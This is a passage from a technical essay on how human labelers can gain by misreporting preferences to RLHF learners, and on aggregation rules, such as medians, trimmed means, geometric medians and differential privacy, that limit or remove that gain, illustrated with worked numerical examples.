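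In the example, a labeler gains by misreporting under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and colleagues (2024). The method fits a reward parameter for each labeler, then picks the policy with the best average reward under cautious estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume enough labels for exact estimates, so the caution makes no difference here.

They also show that a labeler can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeler. The outputs are the same as before, but labeler 2 now values both features equally, with parameter (1/2, 1/2). If both labelers report honestly, the worst-off labeler gets 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b, so the learner picks a. If labeler 1 again reports (1, −1), a appears to give them nothing, so the learner switches to b and labeler 1 gets 3/4.

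Under this rule labeler 1 gains by appearing to get less reward than is true, without misreporting the weight on plain language. Reporting (1/2, 0), which means answering more randomly than an honest labeler would, makes labeler 1 appear to get 1/4 from a and 3/8 from b, and the learner again picks b. So labelers gain by overstating the strength of their preferences when the learner averages rewards, and can gain by understating it when the learner protects the worst off. Lying does not always lower average welfare. Here it raises the average from 1/2 to 9/16, but it lowers the worst-off labeler's reward, which the method is meant to maximise, from 1/2 to 3/8.

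### One labeler against ten

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a near-worst case for the damage one lying labeler can do under Pessimistic Social Welfare. The construction uses a limit B on the length of reward parameters, a limit L on the length of feature vectors, and a quantity that can be made as small as desired. In an example with eleven labelers, B = L = 1 and the small quantity is 0.1. The three features are brevity, sources and headings.

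Labeler 1 cares only about sources, with parameter (0, 1, 0). Ten other labelers care mildly about brevity, with parameter (0.1, 0, 0). Nobody cares about headings. Output a is brief, with features (0.99, 0, 0). Output b is full of headings and cites a few sources, with features (0, 0.1, 0.995). Output a gives each of the ten labelers a reward of 0.099, for a total of 0.99, and gives labeler 1 nothing. Output b gives labeler 1 a reward of 0.1 and everyone else nothing.

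If labeler 1 reports honestly, the learner produces a. Labeler 1 would have to exaggerate about tenfold to get b, but their honest report already has the maximum length that the cap allows. Instead they report (0, 0, 1), as if they cared only about headings. The reported total for b becomes 0.995, just above a's 0.99, so the learner produces b. Labeler 1 gains 0.1, and total welfare falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

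As the small quantity shrinks, total welfare after the lie approaches zero, while the total under honest reporting approaches BL. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Kleine Buening and colleagues summarise this by saying that a single strategic labeler can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare.

That summary gives the right share of welfare lost, but the amount depends on whether welfare is a sum or an average. The proof adds up the labelers' rewards, whereas the paper's definition of welfare averages them, and average welfare falls only from 0.09 to 0.009. Replacing a true parameter with a false one changes a labeler's reported gap between two outputs by at most 4BL, and the learner divides this by the number of labelers k. So with exact estimates, one liar can reduce average welfare by at most 4BL/k, which is 0.004 for a thousand labelers with B = L = 1. The share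 lost is large in the example because the other ten labelers have very weak preferences. A hundred liars among a thousand labelers could reduce average welfare by a hundred times as much as one liar.

The lie about headings is also riskier than false certainty. If there were a third output with features (0, 0, 1), all headings and no sources, the learner would choose it and labeler 1 would get nothing. To lie profitably about a feature, a labeler has to know roughly which outputs are available and what the other labelers want.

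With few labels, the outcome depends partly on chance, but the incentive to lie remains. If each labeler compares a and b 100 times and the learner adds up the fitted gaps, b wins about 9% of the time through random error when everyone is honest, and about half the time with the lie.

### Pooled labels as a Borda count

Standard RLHF doesn't fit labelers separately, so it offers them a different opening. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a learner fits one Bradley–Terry model to labels from people who want different things. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model free to give every output any score. Each labeler picks the output they prefer, without error. They define the Borda count of an output as the average probability that a randomly chosen labeler prefers it to another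 output:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of outputs. Their theorem is that the pooled fit ranks outputs in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is an old voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. So a developer who pools labels is running a Borda election, whether or not they had any voting rule in mind.

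Maximum-likelihood fitting makes each output's predicted number of comparison wins equal its actual number, apart from a small adjustment for the penalty that keeps scores finite. An output with more wins therefore gets a higher score, no matter which outputs it beat.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked this on a simulated problem whose options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its own number. An option at 0.8 or above was worth either twice its number or zero, with equal chance. Expected value therefore rises smoothly through 0.8, but the Borda count drops from about 0.9 to 0.45, because the riskier options are worth zero half the time and then lose nearly every comparison. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

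Voters in a Borda election can have a reason to misreport. Suppose three labelers compare every pair among four outputs. Labeler 1 ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. If all three answer honestly, B wins 8 comparisons and A wins 7. If Labeler 1 answers honestly except for claiming to prefer both C and D to B, B wins only 6, so Labeler 1's favorite, A, comes first.

| Output | Comparisons won, all honest | Comparisons won, labeler 1 lying |
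|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

Two false answers move A to the top of the pooled ranking, even though two of the three labelers still prefer B to A. The fit counts B's losses to C and D as much as it would count a loss to A.

Labeler 1 gave false answers about pairs they care little about in order to win the pair they do care about, which is not exaggeration in the sense used so far. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes the same tactic on public leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. Supporters of model A vote for a third model C over B, even though they think B is better. They must first work out which model wrote which answer, because these leaderboards hide the names. A labeler in RLHF doesn't have to do this, because the label attaches to the output itself, but they do need to know which outputs are the close rivals.

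The labelers with a reason to misreport may be those whom pooling serves badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although the minority who need the information would gain far more from it than everyone else would lose. A low-income student who understood how votes are counted could help by strategically misreporting, voting down whatever competes with the grant information, and this might well raise welfare.

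### When pooled training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that pooled training is strategyproof if labelers answer without randomness and the mix of labeled questions matches the mix the system receives in use. Each question is a choice between two outputs, and they assume that the trained system picks each output with its Bradley–Terry probability under the fitted rewards.

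Their proof uses the same property of the fit that produces the Borda count. Let α_z be the difference in features between the two outputs in question z, q_z the frequency of that question, and μ_z the share of labels that favor the first output. With σ the logistic function, the fitted parameter satisfies

$$\sum_z q_z\,\sigma(\alpha_z \cdot \hat\theta)\,\alpha_z \;=\; \sum_z q_z\,\mu_z\,\alpha_z$$

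Each labeler's reward is linear in the features, so the left side determines how much reward each labeler gets from the system. The right side determines what they would get if the system answered every question by copying the answer of a randomly chosen labeler. The equality holds even if the model fits some individual questions badly.

A labeler gains nothing from a false answer under a copying rule. If the system copies labeler 1's answer on one question in eleven, a false answer gives labeler 1 the worse output whenever the system copies it, and changes nothing else.

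If honest answers contain randomness, the incentive returns. A labeler with a gap of 1 gives their preferred answer only 73% of the time, and would rather have the system copy it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under these conditions the labeler's reward keeps rising the more they overstate their strength, so there is no best lie. It doesn't rise by much, however. For a question with gap g, the most a labeler can gain by answering with certainty is

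$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{g}{1+e^{g}}$$

which is never more than about 0.28/k and peaks at a gap of about 1.3. Pooled training in this setting therefore has an incentive slack η of at most 0.28/k, or 0.025 with eleven labelers. The gain is small on close calls because little is at stake, and small on clear cases because honest labelers already answer consistently.

### Which assumption makes the difference

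The example of the eleven labelers shows why these results don't conflict. Suppose each labeler casts one deterministic vote for a or b. Ten vote for a, and labeler 1 votes for b. Labeler 1 would cast the same vote whether they care about sources or pretend to care about headings, so lying gains them nothing. A system that always follows the majority produces a, for a total welfare of 0.99. A system that copies a random labeler produces b one time in eleven, for an average total welfare of 0.91.

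Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that answers are partly random. In their model, the ten labelers with a gap of 0.099 pick a only 52 or 53 times in 100. This randomness also lets labeler 1 change the result of pooled training. The share of pooled labels favoring b rises from about 48% when all eleven answer honestly to 52% when labeler 1 always picks b, and a system that always produces the higher-scoring output then switches to b.

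The Borda result still assumes error-free answers, but it no longer assumes that the labeled questions match the questions in use. Suppose the eleven labelers also compare a and b with ten further outputs, which all of them rank below both. With honest labels, a wins 120 comparisons and b wins 111. If labeler 1 claims that every one of the ten worse outputs beats a, then a wins only 110, and a reward model free to score each output separately ranks b first, even though ten of the eleven labelers voted for a over b. If the system only has to choose the best output, labeler 1 loses nothing by giving those ten false answers, because a comparison between a and a much worse output never comes up in use.

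Matching the questions is not enough, because the system must also answer by chance. In the example with three labelers and four outputs, suppose A, B, C and D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to labeler 1, and all six pairs come up equally often in use. If the system answers by chance, the two false answers lower labeler 1's average value by 1/6 per question, because the system now chooses C and D over B more often. If it always gives the higher-scoring output, the same false answers change its ranking from B, A, C, D to labeler 1's own ranking of A, B, C, D, and raise labeler 1's average value by 1/6 per question.

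Answering by chance corresponds to β = 1 in the formula for the ideal policy, if the starting model produces the two outputs equally often. With a much larger β, the trained system nearly always gives the higher-scoring output, and the strategyproof result no longer applies. A learner that holds a separate vote on each question doesn't depend on β.

Wojtowicz and colleagues report how randomly people answered when choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. About 23% of the questions were repeats, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of the repeats. Someone who gives their usual answer 93.1% of the time has a Bradley–Terry gap of about 2.6 and would gain about 0.18/k per question by always giving that answer, roughly two thirds of the maximum.

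## Why a robust learner still rewards exaggeration

Robust rules limit how far a false report can move the result, but the limit is rarely zero. The person who lies chooses the direction, so they can still push the result the way they want.

### One false report, then five

Eleven people share an assistant and vote on how detailed its answers should be, from 0 to 10. Each wants the result to be as close as possible to their preferred setting, and those settings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The rule drops the lowest and highest votes and averages the other nine, much as the trimmed fit of Mandal and colleagues drops the labels that fit worst. If everyone votes honestly, the result is 5.

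This trimmed mean limits the damage from vandalism. If one of the people who want 6 typed 1,000 instead, the plain mean of all eleven reports would jump to about 95, while the trimmed mean would move only from 5 to 5.33. But a person who wants 6 can also get 5.33 by reporting 10, and prefers that to 5. The rule drops the 10 but keeps the 9 that it would otherwise have dropped. In general, a report beyond the range of the other ten counts as the nearest end of that range. So the 10 counts as a 9 instead of a 6, which adds 3 to the sum that the rule divides by nine.

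The people who want 7 and 8 can do the same, raising the result to 5.22 and 5.11 respectively if each lies alone. The person who wants 9 gains nothing by lying alone, because the rule drops the highest report whatever it is. Once somebody else reports 10, however, the 9 counts, and changing it to 10 also raises the result. If all five people who want more than 5 report 10, the result is 6.44.

The plain mean would have been only 6.27. Trimming removes one false 10 and the honest 1. The 1 is further from the average, so removing both raises the result. Dropping more reports doesn't help until the rule drops nearly all of them. Every rule in the table gives 5 when everyone is honest.

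| Reports dropped from each end | One person who wants 6 reports 10 | All five people above 5 report 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.36 | 6.27 |
| 1 | 5.33 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 5.29 | 6.57 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 6.60 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Heavier trimming reduces what a lone liar gains, but over most of the range it increases what five liars gain. The last row shows the ordinary median, which keeps only the middle report.

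Sports judging has the same weakness. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (2026) points out that a judge who favors a competitor should still give the highest possible score. The panel will drop that score, but another judge's high score then stays in the average. The International Organization of Securities Commissions nevertheless recommends trimmed means because they reduce each person's incentive to manipulate. The first column of the table gives that claim limited support. The 2026 paper suggests that reputation may also help, since a judge who wants to look unbiased will want to avoid having their score dropped.

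### The corruption fraction depends on the rule

Dropping one report from each end guards against one bad report in eleven, an ε of about 0.09, but five of the eleven reports were false, an ε of 0.45. The five liars were ordinary users, not outside attackers, and the voting rule gave them a reason to lie.

The robust guarantee relies on a value of ε that the developer assumes. When people misreport in response to the rule, ε also depends on the rule, so the developer can't set it in advance. Choosing a larger ε produces a different rule with its own incentives, as the table shows. The developer also can't estimate ε from the labels, since a strategic labeler's answers can look honest.

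The dependence can also help the developer. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) argue in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* that the advantage of treating errors as strategic is that the data can arrive uncontaminated if the rule aligns people's incentives correctly. An adversary who wants to do damage would not respond to incentives this way.

If each lie costs money, the number of false reports depends on how many the liar needs. *From Means to Medians* (2025) studies a manipulator who wants to shift a benchmark and pays for every price they alter. Suppose they raise each altered price by one and a half times the shift they want. Under the plain mean, they must alter two thirds of the prices. If the rule drops a quarter of the prices from each end, they need to alter only 58%, because trimming equally from both ends increases the share of false prices when they are already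 the majority. The paper proves that, under its cost assumptions and when the desired shift is large enough, every increase in trimming makes manipulation cheaper, so the plain mean is the most expensive of these rules to manipulate.

Counting false reports can also miss how widespread a distortion is. Lai and Bayraktar (2018), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators*, note that classical robust statistics assumes that some of the data, usually more than half, is untouched, so its results don't directly apply when an attacker can change every data point a little. They cap the total size of the changes instead, and find that the estimator least sensitive to small changes everywhere does poorly against a few wild outliers. For example, the mean never moves by more than the average change in the reports, but a single report can move it without limit.

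Exaggerated preference labels fall between these two cases. A labeler who fakes a 95% preference for A when their true rate is 73% falsifies about 22 of every 100 answers. If all labelers do this for whichever output they favor, the corrupted fraction ε is 0.22, even though none of them misstates which output they prefer. For a dataset with 1,000 features, Mandal and colleagues' robust bounds stop being informative at values of ε well below 0.01.

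### When everyone manipulates

So far only the people above 5 have lied. The result, 6.44, is now too high for the two who want 6, and either of them can bring it to exactly 6 by reporting 6 again. The people below 5 are much worse off than under honest reporting, so they have a reason to report 0. The vote can settle with five reports of 0, five of 10 and one honest 5. Nobody can then do better by changing their own report, and the trimmed mean is 5, the same as under honest reporting, even though ten of the eleven reports are false.

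These reports form a Nash equilibrium, and Hossain and Shah study such equilibria in regression. As in their simpler setting, each person reports a number between 0 and 1 and wants the fitted value to be close to their true one, but each person now has a different data point with its own fitted value. The learner raises the size of each error to a power p greater than 1 and minimises the sum, with or without a convex penalty on the coefficients. Ordinary least squares is the case where p is 2 and there is no penalty. Hossain and Shah prove that an equilibrium always exists and that every equilibrium gives the same fit.

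In any equilibrium, each strategic person either gets exactly the value they want or reports an extreme. Raising a report always raises the fitted value, so someone whose fitted value is too low would raise their report unless it were already 1. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) proves a similar result for the mean and related rules, in which all but at most one person exaggerate as far as the scale allows. In the vote on detail, that person is the one who wants 5.

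For the plain mean, the economists Renault and Trannoy worked out that the equilibrium result is the median of a list containing the n people's true values and n + 1 fixed values, spaced evenly from the bottom of the scale to the top. For the eleven people, the fixed values are 0, 0.91, 1.82 and so on up to 10, and the median of all 23 numbers is 5. Equilibrium doesn't always restore the honest result. If eight people want 2 and three want 10, the honest mean is 4.18, but in equilibrium the eight report 0, the three report 10, and the mean is 2.73. This raises the total squared error by 17%, although it reduces the total distance between the result and what people want.

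Hossain and Shah show that some strategyproof rule would produce the equilibrium fit from honest reports, by computing where the manipulation would have ended. So a developer whose users all manipulate skilfully already gets the output of a strategyproof rule, but the data are full of zeros and ones instead of what people want. The theorem requires every report to have a strict effect on the result, a condition that trimming violates. Under the trimmed mean, eleven reports of 0 are also an equilibrium, because no one person can move the result from 0.

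When the learner fits a single number, the worst-case damage is the factor given earlier, which grows in proportion to the number of people. Hossain and Shah prove that the factor has no limit when the learner fits a line with no penalty on the coefficients. Their proof uses four people, for example at positions 0, 0.45, 0.55 and 1, with true values of 0, 0.455, 0.545 and 1. An honest least-squares line passes within 0.006 of all four values. The two people in the middle can remove their remaining error only by exaggerating enormously, because points near the middle of a line hardly affect its slope. In equilibrium they report 1 and 0. The line flattens and passes exactly through their true values, but the two people at the ends are each off by 0.054. Each person in the middle has reduced their own error by about 0.005 and increased the error of someone at the end by about ten times as much.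 The total squared error is about 101 times its honest value, and moving the middle points closer together raises this factor without limit.

Typical cases are milder. In one of Hossain and Shah's experiments, the squared error was 27% higher when a tenth of the people were strategic and about twice as high when all were. On another dataset the effect was smaller. With everyone strategic, the error at equilibrium rose steadily with the power p. A smaller p gives less weight to large errors, so a more robust loss function did reduce the damage here. These results assume that people know one another's reports and keep adjusting their own until nobody can improve. Labelers rarely know that much, and Hossain and Shah list incomplete information as future work.

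### The same lie in preference labels

Lies are even harder to detect in preference labels. Suppose the 100 comparisons of A and B from before come from 100 people who each value A at 1 more than B. Honest answers split 73 to 27, since mild supporters of A sometimes choose B. If ten of those who would have said B say A instead, the split becomes 83 to 17, and a plain fit's estimate of the gap rises from 0.99 to 1.59.

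A learner that trims ten labels moves to 2.47, because it never drops a label that agrees with the majority. The ten false labels look like the most reliable data in the set, and the learner discards ten of the 17 honest labels that contradict them. The other corrections introduced earlier respond like this:

| Method | Honest labels (73 to 27) | Ten people exaggerate (83 to 17) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
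| Plain fit | 0.99 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| Flip-rate correction, ρ = 0.1 | 1.31 | 2.34 | 1.03 |
| Trimming ten labels | 1.46 | 2.47 | 1.02 |
| R3M, λ = 1/2 | 1.48 | 2.17 | 0.69 |

All three corrections reward the exaggeration more than the plain fit does. How much this matters depends on how the learner uses the gap. If it samples between A and B with β = 1, ten false labels raise the share of A by 10 percentage points under the plain fit, from 73% to 83%, and by 11 points under trimming, from 81% to 92%. If it adds the gap to those of other groups and picks the option with the highest total, trimming gives the liars about 1.7 times as much influence over the total as the plain fit does.

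A learner can stay near the truth under attack and still respond strongly to each false label. In the earlier attack, which flipped ten labels from A to B, the trimmed fit came out at 0.85, much closer to the true gap of 0.99 than the plain fit's 0.53. But a labeler deciding whether to lie compares what the learner does after the lie with what it would have done after an honest answer. The trimmed fit is 1.46 on honest labels, so the attack moved it by 0.61, while it moved the plain fit by only 0.46.

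Robust welfare guarantees similarly allow lies that benefit the liar. Suppose one of 1,000 labelers can gain an extra reward of 1 by lying, which reduces the others' total reward by 2. Average welfare falls by 0.001, which almost any robust bound would permit, and the labeler still has an incentive to lie.

### The geometric median

Trimming is a fairly weak form of robustness, so a stronger rule might do better. When each labeler has their own reward parameter, the learner has to combine vectors, and a common robust choice is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, describe it as a tug-of-war in which every voter pulls the result towards their own report with the same force, regardless of distance. The result settles where the pulls cancel.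 Under the mean, the pull grows with distance, so one distant report can drag the result anywhere.

Equal pulls mean that no minority can move the result without limit. Let R be the distance from the honest voters' geometric median to the most distant honest report. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that s liars and t honest voters, with s smaller than t, always produce a result within

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{1 - (s/t)^2}}$$

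of the honest geometric median. With 10 liars among 100 voters this is 1.006R, with 40 it is 1.34R, and with 49 it is 3.6R. The breakdown point, which is the fraction of bad reports that can move an estimator without limit, is therefore one half. For the plain mean, a single report is enough.

A voter can still gain by lying, even with only three voters. Suppose the reports are combined by their geometric median, the point where equal pulls toward each report cancel, and each voter wants the result to be as close as possible to their own vector. One wants (0, 0), another wants (0, 2), and the third wants such a large first coordinate that they pull straight to the right. Three equal pulls cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart, so honest reports give (0.58, 1), which is 1.15 from the second voter's target. If the second voter exaggerates and reports (0, 3), the result moves to (0.87,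 1.5), which is only 1 from their true target.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues then prove that no fixed factor limits this kind of gain. Their counterexample places equal numbers of honest voters at the four points (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), with X at least 8. At the center, every voter's pull is nearly horizontal. The pulls resist a sideways move only weakly because it barely changes their directions, but they strongly resist a move up or down, which tilts them all. One extra voter can therefore shift the result about X² times as far sideways as vertically, and the points that voter can move it to form a very flat ellipse.

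Suppose the extra voter's honest result falls short of their target by X units sideways for every 1 unit vertically. Honest reporting uses part of the voter's pull in the vertical direction, where it has almost no effect. Reporting a vector closer to the horizontal axis moves the result along the edge of the ellipse to a point much nearer the target. For X = 8, the honest result is about four times as far from the target as the result of the best lie, and for X = 100 it is about 50 times as far.

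However, a large factor need not mean a large gain. In the proof, the distance between the honest result and the target is V^(−3/2), where V is the number of other voters. With 10,000 voters, that is one millionth of a unit, so the liar gains a negligible amount by removing most of it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that the gain is large only if the target lies in a very precise place, and that such strong incentives are unlikely in practice.

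The problem may be worse when many voters respond to the incentive to exaggerate. The best lie leans towards the direction in which voters already disagree most. If everyone leans that way, the reports become flatter than the true preferences, which strengthens the incentive to lean further. Eventually the vote might depend only on the most polarized dimension.

In large populations, the gain from lying is provably limited. If the other voters' reports come independently from a smooth distribution with at least five dimensions, then with enough voters the gain factor is, with high probability, barely above a limit set by the distribution's shape. This limit depends on Λ, the ratio of the resistance in the stiffest direction to the resistance in the loosest one. When resistance is equal in all directions, Λ and the limit are both 1, so lying gains almost nothing. When Λ is 4, the limit lies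 between 1.25 and 4. In a simulation with 500,000 reports in two dimensions and a bloc of liars holding 1% of the vote, the gain grew as the distribution became more elongated.

The limit rises if voters also care most about the polarized dimension, which is plausible for political questions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose a version of the rule that weakens pulls in that direction, but they leave open how to compute the right adjustment. Voters who weigh the dimensions differently would also need different adjustments.

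### What a limit on influence does guarantee

Robustness still helps with incentives, because a labeler who can barely move the result can barely gain by lying. Suppose that changing one labeler's reports moves the result by at most Δ, whatever the others report, and that the labeler's reward changes by at most L per unit of movement. Writing x for the result,

$$J_i(x_{\text{lie}}) - J_i(x_{\text{truth}}) \;\le\; L\,\lVert x_{\text{lie}} - x_{\text{truth}} \rVert \;\le\; L\Delta .$$

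The incentive slack η is then at most LΔ. In the vote on detail, reward falls by 1 per unit of distance, so L is 1. One report can move the trimmed mean by at most 10/9, so Δ is about 1.1. The largest gain in the example was 0.33. With 1,000 voters, the bound falls to 10/998, or about 0.01. The plain mean has nearly the same bound, 10/1,000, so the small bound comes from the number of voters and the limited scale, and trimming doesn't improve it.

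Δ has to measure movement in what the labeler cares about, which in RLHF is the policy, not the reward estimate. Suppose 999 labelers together prefer output a to output b by a total of 1.5, and the last labeler prefers b by 1. An honest report leaves a ahead. If the last labeler instead reports a gap of 2, the average reward gap moves by only 0.001, but this puts b ahead. A system that always produces the output with the highest estimated reward then switches to b, and the labeler gains the full 1 by exaggerating.

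A system that chooses its answers randomly has no such jump. If the starting model produces a and b equally often, the chance of b changes by at most β/4 per unit of reward gap. With β = 5, the same lie raises the chance of b by about 0.00125, which is also the labeler's gain. With β = 10,000, it raises the chance from under 1% to over 99%, so the bound is useless again. A weak penalty for departing from the starting model (a large β) therefore undermines the incentive guarantee, because it makes the policy depend sharply on the estimated rewards.

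McSherry and Talwar's *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007) turned this idea into a general design method. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^γ, for some small γ. This property was originally meant to stop anyone from learning much about an individual from the output, but it also limits the gain from lying. If rewards are between 0 and 1, lying can raise a person's expected reward by at most 1 − e^(−γ) (about 0.095 for γ = 0.1), whatever their preferences. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania's *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) define approximate truthfulness in the same way as the slack η here, and add the assumption that people care only about their average reward.

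One of McSherry and Talwar's methods picks each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The ideal RLHF policy has the same form, since it multiplies the starting model's probabilities by e^(βr). Suppose 1,000 labelers contribute equally, reward parameters and feature vectors have length at most 1, and the learner recovers each labeler's reported parameter exactly. One labeler can then change any output's average reward by at most 0.002. Each output's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(0.004β), so with β = 5 the policy is differentially private with γ = 0.02. Since rewards run from −1 to 1, no labeler can gain more than 0.04 by lying, however many outputs there are.

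That protects against one liar at a time. If 100 labelers tell the same lie, the factor can reach e², or about 7.4, and together they may move the policy a long way, though each contributes very little. A small slack deters them only if lying has a downside for them, such as effort or the risk of getting caught.

The same insensitivity means that a lie hardly harms the liar either, so every report is almost optimal, including a false one. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) addresses this weakness by running the private rule nearly all the time and, with a small probability, a second rule under which lying clearly hurts the liar. A liar gains so little under the private rule that even a rare penalty can outweigh the gain. When each person's reward depends only on their own information and the outcome, the combined rule is fully strategyproof, and its average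 result falls short of the best possible by an amount on the order of one over the square root of the number of people.

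## Learners that remove the gain from misreporting

The ordinary median of the eleven votes on detail is 5, and the person who wants 6 cannot raise it by exaggerating. Five votes are below 5 and five are above it, and changing a 6 to a 10 leaves both counts the same. That person can move the median only by voting below 5, which takes it further from 6. The same holds in reverse for people who want less than 5. Even if all five people who want more than 5 act together, they cannot raise the median, because the other six votes are 5 or lower.

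This argument assumes that each person has a favorite setting and likes the result less the further it moves from that setting in either direction. The two directions can matter unequally, so someone who wants 6 may mind 5 much less than 7. The rule must also never average votes. If two people want 4 and 6 and the rule averages their votes to 5, the person who wants 6 can get it by voting 8. With an even number of votes, the rule must always take the lower of the two middle votes or always take the upper one.

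Chen and colleagues build on a theorem that Hervé Moulin proved in 1980. It covers rules that choose a point on a scale after n people each report their favorite point, and that treat everyone alike. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it returns the median of the n reports and n + 1 extra votes that the designer fixed in advance. With eleven people, putting six of the twelve extra votes at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median. Putting eight at 0 and four at 10 gives the fourth-lowest report, which is 4 in the example. Under that rule, the assistant goes above a given level of detail only if at least eight of the eleven people ask for more than that level. Spacing the twelve extra votes evenly gives the rule that Renault and Trannoy found at the equilibrium of the plain mean.

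### Fitting a line by absolute errors

The median is also the number with the smallest total distance to the votes. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia used this fact to extend strategyproofness to regression by minimising the sum of absolute errors instead of squared errors. In their setting, which Hossain and Shah also study, each person reports the value of one data point whose position is public.

In the earlier example, the middle two of four people flattened the least-squares line by exaggerating. If the line is fitted with absolute errors instead, the best line for honest reports runs through the points of the two people at the ends and misses each of the middle two by 0.005. When the middle two again report 1 and 0, the best line stays the same.

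A line that passes 0.002 closer to a middle person's true value than the honest fit does must add at least 0.002 to the other people's total absolute error, because otherwise it would have a lower total error than the honest fit. A report further away doesn't change this comparison, because moving the line 0.002 closer to that report also reduces the absolute error by 0.002. With squared error, moving the line from 0.005 to 0.003 away from the true value reduces the error by 0.000016, but moving it 0.002 closer to the false report of 1 reduces the error by about 0.0022, over a hundred times as much.

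Several lines can tie for the smallest total error, and a liar might then influence which one the learner picks. Dekel and his co-authors therefore break ties by a fixed measure of the line's size. They prove that no group can then misreport to benefit one member without hurting another. Chen and colleagues show that this result still holds if the developer gives people different weights, provided that the weights depend only on the public positions, and if the developer adds a convex penalty on the coefficients. Both changes are common in machine learning.

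Not every rule related to the median stays strategyproof when extended to fitting a line. When people vote on a single number, returning the fourth-lowest vote is strategyproof. Quantile regression extends this rule to lines by penalising errors above and below the line at different rates, but Chen and colleagues give an example in which it rewards lying. They also develop a second family of strategyproof methods from the resistant line, an older statistical method that splits the points into a left and a right group and balances the points above and below the line within each group.

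In these regressions, each person reports a number and cares about the fit at one point, whereas a labeler reports comparisons, from which the learner has to estimate a reward parameter, and cares about everything the policy does.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to reward parameters in an algorithm they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates).

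The learner fits a reward parameter to each labeler's comparisons separately. Around each fit it draws a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the parameter the labeler answered from. The region is narrow in directions where the compared outputs differed a lot, wide where they differed little, and smaller overall the more comparisons the labeler made. The learner then picks one parameter from each labeler's region and takes the median weight on each feature separately. Doing this for every possible choice of parameters gives a set M of candidate medians, and the learner chooses the policy with the best worst case over that set:

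$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in M}\ \theta \cdot z_\pi, \qquad M = \{\mathrm{med}(\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k) : \theta_i \in C_i\}$$

Here C_i is labeler i's confidence set and z_π is the average feature vector of policy π's outputs. Mandal and colleagues' learner is similarly cautious, but uses a single confidence set for all labelers.

With the median, labeler 1 gains nothing from the lie about headings, which had let labeler 1 outweigh ten others who cared mildly about brevity. With exact fits, the median weights are 0.1 on brevity and 0 on both sources and headings, whether labeler 1 reports the truth or pretends to care only about headings, so the learner produces the brief output in both cases.

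### Why the achievable policies must form a box

Taking medians feature by feature does not by itself make a learner strategyproof, because the policy may have to trade one feature against another. Suppose three labelers care about detail and plain language, and the system can produce only two outputs. The first scores 1 on detail and 0 on plain language, and the second scores 0 on detail and 1 on plain language.

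| | Weight on detail | Weight on plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Labeler 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Labeler 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Median, labeler 1 reports (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.1 |

If all labelers report honestly, the learner produces the plain output and labeler 1 gets 0.8. If labeler 1 claims not to care about plain language, the median weight on plain language falls to 0.1, the learner switches to the detailed output, and labeler 1 gets 1.

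Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the achievable feature averages form a box. If each feature runs from −1 to 1, every combination of values in those ranges must have a policy that achieves it. In the example, some policy would then score 1 on both detail and plain language. If everyone were honest, the learner would choose that policy, and labeler 1 would get 1.8 and could not get more by lying.

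In a box, the best policy for any reward parameter puts each feature with a positive weight at the top of its range and each feature with a negative weight at the bottom. The learner therefore needs only the sign of each median weight, and in effect holds a separate majority vote on whether there should be more or less of each feature. A labeler who wants more detail gains nothing by claiming to want less, and exaggerating how much more they want has the same effect as telling the truth. The proof relies on the box both to keep the features separate and to make the size of each weight irrelevant.

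This is a strong assumption. It fails if increasing one feature decreases another, as with length and brevity, and nothing suggests that the thousands of features inside a language model can be adjusted independently. The sides of the box must also be parallel to the feature axes. Replacing the features with an equivalent set, such as the sum and difference of the original two, can change the medians and tilt the box, and then the proof no longer applies.

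A reward that is linear in the level of detail also can't represent a preference for a middle setting, because it implies that a labeler always wants either more detail or less. A developer could add features such as "close to 5" and "close to 10" to represent such preferences, but no policy can get the maximum score on both, so the achievable scores no longer form a box. The vote on detail therefore doesn't fit the assumption, even though the median works perfectly there.

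### The gain that remains

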